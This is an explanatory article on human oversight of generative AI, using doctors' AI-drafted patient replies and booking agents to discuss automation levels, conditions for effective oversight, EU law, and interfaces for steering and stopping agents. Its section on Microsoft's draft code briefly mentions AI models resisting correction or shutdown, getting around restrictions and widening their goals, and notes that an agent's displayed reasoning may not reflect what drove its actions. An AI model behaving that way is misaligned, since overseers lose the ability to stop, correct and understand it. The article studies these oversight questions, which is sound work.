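# Human control and explainable interfaces in generative AI

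## Generative AI and the idea of human-centred design

Generative AI consists of models that produce new text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. Examples include ChatGPT, which writes text, and Midjourney, which makes pictures. Human-centred design of these products aims to keep the people who use them in charge of the result. Designers have four main strategies. They add controls that let people intervene, explain what the system produced, record where content and claims come from, and shape interfaces so that people continue to interact with each other.

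### A doctor's inbox

All four strategies matter to a doctor who answers patients' messages using drafts by a language model, a generative model for text. Nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, a secure website where patients can write to their care team, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The number of messages patients wrote rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to a study in the medical journal JAMA, reported in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Replying often continues after the working day ends, and several large hospital systems have introduced language models to write a first draft.

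*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of clinicians in 14 specialties at a large Dutch academic hospital in 2024, gives the clearest account of how the software makes a draft. A small model first sorted each message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, the text that instructs a model. The software added the patient's message to the prompt, along with selected items from the chart such as age, allergies, current medication and future appointments. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote the draft. In the usual arrangement, the doctor sees the draft below the patient's message and either edits it or starts from a blank page, and the patient receives only what the doctor sends.

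A drafting model of this kind only writes, whereas an agent is a generative model with tools that also let it take actions. Agents have reached the same clinics. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that Epic, the American company that supplies the Dutch hospital's record system, now lets its agents look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. An agent with the right tools could book a blood test that a drafting model can only propose. A mistake in a draft has no effect until the doctor acts on it, but a mistaken booking may already have taken the slot from another patient. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, treats agents as the greater risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

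### Why a generated reply is hard to check

Engineers train a language model by running very large amounts of text through it, rather than by writing rules for what it should answer. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the "weights", the strengths of the connections inside the model. The trained model composes new text from the patterns it has learned.

Many other AI products learn in a similar way but have a narrower job. A classifier sorts its input into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a mole benign or malignant. One can check its labels against biopsy results and count the false alarms and misses. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He et al., 2024) argues that such counts are meaningless when the output is an artefact. The user of a generative model specifies a result but not how to produce it, so the output can contain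 almost anything. A generated reply to a worried patient may combine reassurance, a diagnosis, a dose and an appointment. The doctor has to check each part and notice what is missing.

A generative AI system can give different replies to the same request, varying in quality as well as wording. Weisz and colleagues call this generative variability. A few trials show how a pocket calculator behaves, but several good drafts from a generative system are weaker evidence that the next one will be good.

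Nor is there a single right reply to compare a draft with. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, measured this directly. They took a clinician's own reply to a message, split it into sentences, and had a specially trained model look for matching content in a draft. Recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. Precision (P) is the share of the draft that the clinician could leave in place. Their score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

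F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If additions and deletions take the same effort, the score estimates how much editing the draft saves. The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26. For comparison, the researchers collected three expert replies to each of 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. The average score was 0.24. A low score therefore does not show that a draft is bad, because a colleague's competent reply would score no better.

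Some of the differences went beyond taste, though. Drafts from small models without special adaptation included questions about symptoms in 2% of cases, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. A medical assessment appeared in 89% of these drafts and 34% of clinicians' replies. A doctor reading such a draft sees a confident explanation where a colleague might have asked a question first.

Generative AI can also hallucinate, producing output that sounds plausible but is wrong, nonsensical or made up. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, attributes this to language models generating text from statistical patterns and not from verified truth. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and drafted replies to patients have improved too. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026),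 in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had produced them. Epic's built-in drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from systems using the newer GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The ratings measured quality, however, and the study did not establish clinical safety. In an earlier test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, which Hu and colleagues include in their review, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

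### Control and automation as separate axes

Human-centred AI is an approach to building AI systems that extend what people can do and keep them in control, instead of harming or replacing them. Xu compares its origin with the personal computer boom of the 1980s, when engineers built mostly for experts and human-centred design arose in response. Xu and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed early frameworks for human-centred AI in 2019 and 2020.

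Shneiderman criticised a way of thinking that dates from 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. On a single scale like this, more automation always means less human control. The car industry uses the same kind of scale, with six levels, for self-driving vehicles.

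In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) replaced the single scale from human control to automation with two axes, one for how much the machine does by itself and one for how much a person can direct it. A mousetrap is low on both. A bicycle gives the rider high control with little automation, and an airbag is the reverse, since nobody has time to intervene in a crash. A phone camera is high on both. It sets focus and aperture and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user previews the picture, chooses when to take it and can touch a different point to focus on.

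He also describes four designs of one product, a device that gives pain medication after surgery, with one design for each corner. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose. A more automated version picks doses from sensor data, though no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for a dose, then locks the trigger for 6 to 10 minutes to prevent overdosing. The design that is high on both axes keeps the trigger, uses machine learning to fit the dose to the patient, explains the limits, and lets hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices from a control centre.

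These examples show that human control and automation can rise together, but not that this happens by itself. Shneiderman warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. Boeing left the 737 MAX's automatic MCAS system out of the user manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. Too much human control can also be deadly, which is why a jet's reverse thrusters engage only once a gauge in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground. There is also no agreed way to measure how much human control or automation a system has, and Shneiderman lists objective measures as future work.

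The software does most of the writing, but the doctor can change or delete every word, so in principle the doctor has control much like a camera user's. The camera user, however, can see at once that the focus is on a bush, while a wrong dose in a well-written paragraph looks like a right one. The doctor's actual control depends on being able to tell a wrong dose from a right one, and *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* notes that supervised drafting takes this ability for granted.

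Researchers also disagree about what to call AI. Shneiderman rejects the word "teammate" and wants computers to remain tools. Xu accepts AI as a possible collaborator, as long as people keep the leading role and final authority. The dispute changes little for the doctor's inbox, since the doctor decides what to send under either view.

### Six principles for generative applications

Shneiderman's examples are mostly machines with a fixed function. Weisz and colleagues, a team at IBM, wrote their six principles in the early years of ChatGPT because existing guidelines dealt mainly with classifiers. They started from the research literature and had 18 design practitioners try the principles on nine commercial products. They then gave the principles to two product teams.

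Three principles address concerns that also applied to older AI. Designing responsibly means solving users' real problems and testing for harms such as bias and misinformation. Designing for mental models means teaching users how the system behaves and how to work with it. Designing for appropriate trust and reliance means helping users judge when to use an output and when to doubt it, if necessary by slowing them down at important decisions.

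The other three concern generation itself. Designing for generative variability means helping users manage several different outputs from one request. Designing for co-creation means letting them influence the process and edit what comes out. Designing for imperfection means marking uncertainty and offering ways to repair a flawed result.

The nine products answered questions or generated images, code or music. None was an agent, so the strategies mostly cover inspecting and improving outputs, with little on approving or reversing actions.

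### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence against it. It can lead to overreliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that overreliance is a behaviour, distinct from trust, and that people usually fall into it without meaning to. For example, a doctor who is very sceptical of the software may still send an incorrect draft late in the evening.

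Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting correct output. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls it understudied and potentially just as harmful. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output.

| | Doctor accepts the draft | Doctor rejects the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Draft is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

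A high success rate does not prove that users rely on a system appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that users of an accurate system can do well simply by complying with it. Suppose that 95 of 100 drafted replies to patients are right. A doctor who sends them all makes 95 good decisions and catches none of the errors. A colleague who stops four of the five wrong drafts, but also rejects ten right ones, makes only 89 good decisions. Which doctor serves patients better depends on how a wrong reply affects a patient and how long it takes to rewrite ten messages, and counting good decisions doesn't measure either.

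The table also fits drafts less neatly than it fits diagnoses. Earlier research mostly used multiple-choice questions with a correct answer, according to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026). A doctor may keep four sentences of a draft, delete one and add a question, so it makes more sense to apply the table to each claim than to the whole message. In one pilot in Hu and colleagues' review, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. An unused draft was not necessarily rejected, however. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that staff at a large New York health system used 19.4% of drafts, but the software also wrote drafts for messages that nobody answered.

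### The four strategies in the clinic

For a doctor using AI to draft messages to patients, control means being able to edit or discard the draft, and both take time. Timothy Burdick, a physician and co-author of the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, reports in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that drafts save colleagues about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He says someone who has to change 75% of a draft may be better off writing from scratch, and guesses that the substantial benefit begins when edits fall below 30%.

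A much larger data set supports the same conclusion. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of 983,154 first replies at Columbia University's medical centre. Average turnaround time rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced AI drafts, but it was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used one. The second figure probably overstates the software's benefit, because clinicians choose which drafts to use and may well choose them for the easy messages.

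An explanation gives the doctor a reason for what the draft says. If the draft advises a patient to stop taking a tablet, the interface might point to an interaction with another drug. This saves the doctor from reconstructing the reasoning, but a reason generated by a language model can be wrong in the same ways as the draft.

Records that link each claim in a draft to its chart entry let the doctor see what the claim is based on. This is especially useful when the model has only part of the chart. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* describes a primary care setting in which the model had access to medications but not to clinic notes. A draft could then agree with the medication list but contradict what the doctor and patient had decided at the last visit. The links would make it easier for the doctor to notice that the draft did not use the notes.

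The last strategy is to keep the doctor as the one who speaks to the patient. A doctor who presses "send" takes responsibility for the message, but it is less clear who is talking. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians rewrote the substance of the drafts and kept the pleasantries. In another, patients could not tell whether a person or a model had written 76% of the messages, so a patient who reads a kind sentence has little way of knowing whether the doctor wrote it.

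## What it means for a person to be in the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output or picks an action, and carries it out. A human is in the loop if the result takes effect only after a person has acted on it, as when a doctor must press "send" before a drafted reply reaches the patient. A human is on the loop if they watch the system run by itself and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if the system runs from start to finish without anyone taking part. Bonnie Docherty used these labels in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch to sort autonomous weapons by whether a person must order an attack, can only call it off, or has no part in it.

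### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels divide the same range more finely. The table applies them to a doctor's inbox. Levels 4 and 5 resemble the drafting tools that hospitals use, and the higher levels are hypothetical.

| Level | What the computer does | In the inbox | The person is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The doctor writes every reply | In the loop |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few, or one | The doctor copies what is useful from one or more drafts | In the loop |
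| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The draft goes out when the doctor presses "send" | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | The draft goes out after ten minutes unless the doctor cancels it | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The doctor gets a copy of each sent reply | On the loop, if the action is reversible |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request or at its own discretion | The doctor may never see the reply | Mostly out of the loop |
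| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nobody at the clinic sees the reply | Out of the loop |

The two vocabularies match poorly from level 7 upwards. A doctor who hears about a booking afterwards can still cancel it, so she has some control over the result, but she has much less control over a message the patient has already read.

Sheridan returned to the scale with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each function has its own level of automation. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they advised more caution about automating decisions than about automating information gathering.

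Under this division, doctors who use the drafting software at the Dutch hospital are firmly in the loop for the last function, because they decide what to send. But the software picks which items from the chart the model sees, and it sorts the message into a category before any doctor reads the draft, so the doctors are nearly out of the loop for those steps. A vendor's promise of a human in the loop therefore means little unless the vendor specifies which step the person controls.

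### Three traditions behind one phrase

Part of the confusion comes from the history of the phrase "in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three traditions. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm, like a pilot who supervises an autopilot and takes over when it fails. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises a consequential act. In machine learning, people label data or rate outputs so that engineers can improve the model.

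People in the loop do different jobs. A pilot may have to stay alert for hours and then act within seconds, while an officer who authorises a strike makes one grave decision. Someone who rates a model's answers makes thousands of small decisions, and boredom is a bigger problem than surprise. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes contractors who grade answers to real users' prompts for OpenAI. According to the news site 404 Media, several of them lost the work because they had used AI to do it.

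Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an AI agent now has all three jobs. The doctor also has them to a degree. She checks her drafts for mistakes that could hurt a patient and authorises the message, and her edits may become training data if the developer collects them.

The doctor also has her own work to finish. Mitchell and colleagues see the user's double role as the central difficulty, because the user of a generative product is both worker and overseer. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program wants a working program, but while the agent runs, they also have to grant permissions, judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and foresee side effects. Providers of chat products tell users that the model can make mistakes and that they should check important information. According to the paper, users have almost no means of doing this, and long use of AI weakens the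 skills they need for it. The doctor has medical training and a professional duty to check, but most chatbot users have had no training as overseers, and many don't know that they have this role.

### What an effective overseer needs

A person can be in the loop and still be unable to prevent anything. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From that purpose they derive four conditions an overseer needs to meet, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient.

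Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. With a factory robot, this may require a stop button. With software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions committee can disregard the recommendation. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options.

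Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what effects they would have. The overseer can be unsure about much of this, as long as she knows enough to avert the risk.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion or tedium can destroy it. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails even though the overseer has done nothing unusual.

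An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. A racist overseer of an admissions system might have all the power and knowledge the job requires, yet use them to overrule good rankings of applicants of colour.

The first three conditions are also, on a common philosophical view, what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. This gives Sterz and colleagues a short formula:

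Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The account is a conceptual argument, and no experiment supports the claim that exactly these four conditions matter. It is also deliberately vague. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and the paper does not specify how much effectiveness a given setting needs.

Epistemic access includes knowing that a risk is imminent, so a doctor who overlooks a wrong dose does not have it, however good her interface is. This makes the condition useful for explaining a failure afterwards but harder to check in advance. To check it, a hospital has to find out how often its doctors notice wrong doses, which it can't learn from a description of the interface.

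Employers can influence some of the conditions through job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and work design research, links self-control to stimulating tasks and autonomy, and links epistemic access to the chance to master the system. Satisfying work may also make good intentions more likely, but no job design will stop an overseer who means harm.

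### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate on weapons. Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Their tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

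Both accounts draw on the same book about moral responsibility, by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Sterz and colleagues ask whether a particular overseer can avert a risk, whereas tracking concerns the behaviour of the whole system and can hold with nobody watching. An airbag satisfies the tracking condition by inflating in the crashes where its engineers and the car's passengers would want it to. An inbox can fail the condition even when a doctor approves every message, for example because the model writes a reassuring message about chest pain when the clinic would want the patient to call an ambulance.

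The wider view has a weakness too, because people in the chain may have conflicting reasons. If the hospital's managers want faster replies and its doctors want more careful ones, the tracking condition alone doesn't determine which reasons the software should respond to, so somebody has to decide.

### Four reviewers without full control

Suppose a clinic lets its doctors reject any draft but ranks them by how many messages they close in an hour. A doctor there has causal power because she can reject a draft, even if doing so is unattractive. She has trouble meeting the other conditions because time pressure limits what she can find out, and her interest in a good ranking competes with her interest in catching errors. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a manager who has to guard a hiring system against unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. Even a sensible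 reporting duty can have this effect, because people who must justify each override may let doubtful outputs pass. McClune complains that the EU's AI Act requires someone who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person. The clinic would have to change how it measures the doctor's work, because a larger "reject" button would do little to help her.

Another doctor has plenty of time, but the draft relies on an outdated medication list and the interface doesn't show this. She can stop the message but has no reason to. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she lacks epistemic access, so she is not morally responsible for the harm even though she pressed "send". She might be responsible if the hospital had warned her that the list was often out of date and she had never checked it. Tracing leads to whoever connected the model to the list and knew its limits, but if no one in the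 chain knew them, then no one had meaningful control.

An alert and well-informed overseer can also run out of time. Under the ten-minute rule at level 6, a doctor examining a patient may read the draft in minute twelve and spot the mistake at once, but be too late to recall the message. Sterz and colleagues note that an override option that lasts only a split second may give the overseer no causal power at all. Weapons with a person on the loop have the same weakness, and a standard example is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. How much time is enough depends on what the overseer can still reverse.

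The fourth reviewer is blamed without having had control. Madeleine Clare Elish named this position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. She discusses the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, public attention focused more on the operators' errors than on the automation they had to work with. A doctor whose name appears under every message is easy to blame in the same way.

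If Sterz and colleagues are right, such blame is mistaken, since a person without power or knowledge is not responsible. People in that position seem to feel this themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. Feelings don't settle who is responsible, but the result suggests that an organisation which keeps a reviewer mainly as someone to blame may find that the reviewer feels little responsibility for what happens.

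### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policy documents from around the world. He argues that the policies assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, while the evidence suggests that they usually can't. A rule that allows a risky system as long as a person oversees it therefore provides no protection. It can also make a flawed system look legitimate and shift responsibility to the person overseeing it. Sterz and colleagues discuss the further irony that developers often build such systems to outperform human experts, who then have to supervise them.

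Green would shift responsibility to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review this justification and evidence before the system went into use.

Sterz and colleagues concede that the evidence is mixed but think it is too early to give up on human oversight. In some studies, operators did identify automated systems' errors. Better designs may also help. In conformal prediction, for example, a classifier proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system decides alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. This form of the technique needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it is of limited use for output such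 as a drafted letter.

This reply shows that oversight can work, but it doesn't answer Green's complaint about rules, since a law can still permit a system whose overseer lacks time or knowledge. The two sides largely agree on what good oversight is and differ mostly on what should happen while nobody knows whether it works. Green would keep the system out of use until there is evidence that oversight works, while a legislator who imposes a general duty of oversight lets the system run in the meantime.

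### What European law requires

The European Union has chosen a general duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the near-final text that Sterz and colleagues analyse, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

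- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

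Most of the list corresponds to causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Little of it corresponds directly to intentions, because the law regulates conduct. A clinic that ranked its doctors by speed could therefore provide everything on the list and still undermine their oversight, although one could argue that it had failed to give them support. Sterz and colleagues also find the list uneven, since it ranges from a very specific stop button to a very open requirement to understand the system's limits. It names automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases, and it does not mention understanding the system's input, which is where the outdated medication list would show up.

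Someone on the loop with a working stop button can be enough to satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not generally require a human in the loop. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities.

These requirements do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Stand-alone systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement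 and critical infrastructure, and the National Law Review lists medical devices in the product group. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission can instead add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation, according to SCL, in *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

Software that drafts replies to patients is not automatically high-risk. If it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, it would belong to the product group and the 2028 date would apply. The Act's separate duties to label generated content are not limited to high-risk systems.

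Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

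The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a reviewer in name only, which is close to what Green fears. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture does not count and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an automated credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. Having an employee of the lender sign the refusal does not necessarily take the case outside the article.

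### Microsoft's draft code

European law addresses the organisations that build and use AI, whereas the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft proposed in September 2026 sets rules for how its own models should behave. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's single overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI. Models must never resist correction or shutdown, and any breach of the code counts as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). An agent that completed its task by getting around a restriction would therefore have failed.

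Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the draft also requires models to stay within the bounds their operators request and forbids them to widen their goals. Any agent a model delegates work to must follow safety limits at least as strict as the model's own and obey shutdown instructions. If a clinic told an agent to fill Thursday's empty appointments, the agent could not rearrange Friday's as well, and a stop order would also apply to any agents it had delegated work to.

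These rules mainly protect the overseer's causal power, since a stop button gives her no real option if the agent can ignore it. They do less to help her know why the agent acted. The draft requires models to show their reasoning, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that the reasoning an agent displays may not be what drove its actions. Whether the rules work in practice is still unknown. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it opened a six-week public consultation. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide model development from 2027.

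## Controls that let a person steer, stop and undo

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to book blood tests for all her patients who are overdue. She can steer the agent when she words the request, reviews its proposed plan, answers its questions and approves or refuses individual bookings. She can also interrupt it, review the finished bookings and cancel the wrong ones. Correcting the agent early causes little disruption because no patient has lost a slot or received a message yet, but that is also when she knows least about what it will do.

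### Stating intent

Most generative products take requests through a text box, which works badly when the user wants to point at something. For *ECHO*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who often make presentations with AI tools. These users wrote long descriptions such as "the blue box on the left, below the pie chart", and the AI would still edit the wrong element.

ECHO is a slide editor in which the user clicks on an element and types what should happen to it. The model then receives the element's exact identifier instead of a description. Fourteen people turned rough material into a five-slide academic presentation with ECHO, and did the same task with PowerPoint and a separate ChatGPT window. With ECHO they gave more instructions, 11.4 on average compared with 8.2, but the instructions were shorter, averaging 12.3 words instead of 34.7. They also finished in 13.2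 minutes instead of 17.8. Clicking probably doesn't explain all of these differences, because ECHO also showed its plans, remembered formatting preferences and removed the need to copy text between windows.

If clinic software worked this way, a doctor could select a test result and type "repeat in three months" without naming the patient or the test.

### Editing the plan

Some agents show a plan before they start. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files, turns a request into a list of steps in plain language. The user can rewrite, delete or add steps, or type a comment to get a new plan. The agent doesn't carry out any steps until the user accepts the plan.

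A person who reads the agent's plan can spot a problem even when the request was clear. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a charger for a Microsoft laptop. The agent plans to search Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger. Similarly, the doctor might see that the agent intends to book every test at the main hospital, although many of her patients live closer to a branch clinic.

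Reading a plan takes time, and longer plans take more. Magentic-UI's plans had a median length of two steps on three of the four benchmarks tested, and the longest had nine. The researchers warn that editing may become too much work as plans get longer. Plain language also limits what a plan can express, since Magentic-UI's plans have no branches or parallel steps.

Twelve people tried the system in one-hour sessions, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Many edited the plans to add their own preferences, and several found this easy. Three were disappointed when the system did not adopt their changes. The agent may also do more within a step than the accepted plan describes. For example, a doctor who accepts "find free appointments" may not expect the agent to reserve them.

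ECHO ties the plan more closely to the action by showing an explanation and a list of operations, such as moving a text box or changing a colour, which the software carries out once the user confirms. The user has to read the list in JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. Participants confirmed 81.3% of the plans, but the paper also gives a rejection rate of 24.1% for what seems to be the same task, and the two figures don't quite match. A high confirmation rate can come from good plans or from careless reading. One participant reported reading every operation because an academic advisor would see the slides.

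### When a system should ask

A question from the agent takes some of the user's attention, but failing to ask can do her much more harm. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) treats the choice of whether to ask as a problem in decision theory. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls this line of work the sharpest early statement of when a system should take the initiative.

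Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails estimated the chance that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she did, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

The same reasoning applies to the doctor's agent. Let p be the chance that she wants a particular booking. The payoffs below are invented, but they reflect that a wrong booking does more harm than a missing one.

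| | She wants the booking | She does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books | +10 | −40 |
| The agent does nothing | −5 | 0 |
| The agent asks first | +10 − 2 = 8 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

The bottom row assumes that the doctor always answers correctly, so that the agent makes every wanted booking and no unwanted one. Asking costs 2 either way. To find the average value of each option, one weights its two payoffs by their chances:

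Acting: 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

Waiting: −5p

Asking: 8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2

Asking is better than waiting when 10p − 2 is greater than −5p, so when p is above 2/15, or about 0.13. Acting is better than asking when 50p − 40 is greater than 10p − 2, so when p is above 0.95. The agent should ask when p is between these two thresholds.

The range of p in which asking is best is wide because a question does much less harm than a wrong booking. At p = 0.8 the user probably wants the booking, but making it without asking is worth 0 on average, while asking is worth 6. An agent that could not ask should act rather than wait whenever p exceeds about 0.73.

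The thresholds change with the situation. If the doctor is examining a patient and the penalty for asking her a question rises from 2 to 6, asking is best only when p is between 0.40 and 0.85. Mistaken approvals also narrow the range. Suppose she approves every booking she wants but also a share e of those she doesn't want. Asking is then worth 10p − 40e(1 − p) − 2. If e is one half, asking is best when p is between about 0.63 and 0.90, and if e is above about 0.82, asking is never best. The case for asking therefore depends on whether people notice what they are approving.

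Horvitz let LookOut's users set the payoffs or the two thresholds themselves. He also designed the program to do less when its inferences were uncertain. For example, if it could not determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. People spent longer on long messages before they were ready for help, so with these LookOut waited longer before offering it.

### Questions from language-model agents

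An agent built on a language model can ask about almost anything, so it also has to choose its question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the model list what the user might want and give each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, the model simulates the likely answers and estimates how much better the final decision would be on average. The agent asks the most valuable question if

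value of deciding after the answer − value of deciding now − cost of asking > 0

In the doctor's example at p = 0.8, this comes to 8 − 0 − 2 = 6. The researchers tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the probabilities come from the model, so an overconfident model will ask too few questions.

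An agent may also be able to find the answer by itself. In the mathematical model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent asks a person after a certain number of failed searches. In one example, it asks at once if the penalty for asking is at most 1.5 units, after three failed searches if the penalty is 8, and after six if it is 60. The doctor's agent should look up a patient's usual clinic before asking the doctor. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds that the number of questions is a poor measure of the burden, because some questions take more effort and some are better justified.

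An agent may complete many more tasks if a user answers a few of its questions. Mozannar and colleagues tested the agent Magentic-UI on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks can require web searches, file reading and code. The agent completed 30.3% on its own. The researchers then added a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written plan for each task and instructions not to give away the answer. Completion rose to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user also gave feedback on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so not all of the gain came from answering the agent's questions. Unlike a person, a simulated user never gets tired or annoyed. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

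In the Magentic-UI study, five of the twelve participants wanted the system to ask more clarifying questions when a task was vague, for example about their budget for a restaurant. Two preferred to get several questions at once instead of one at a time.

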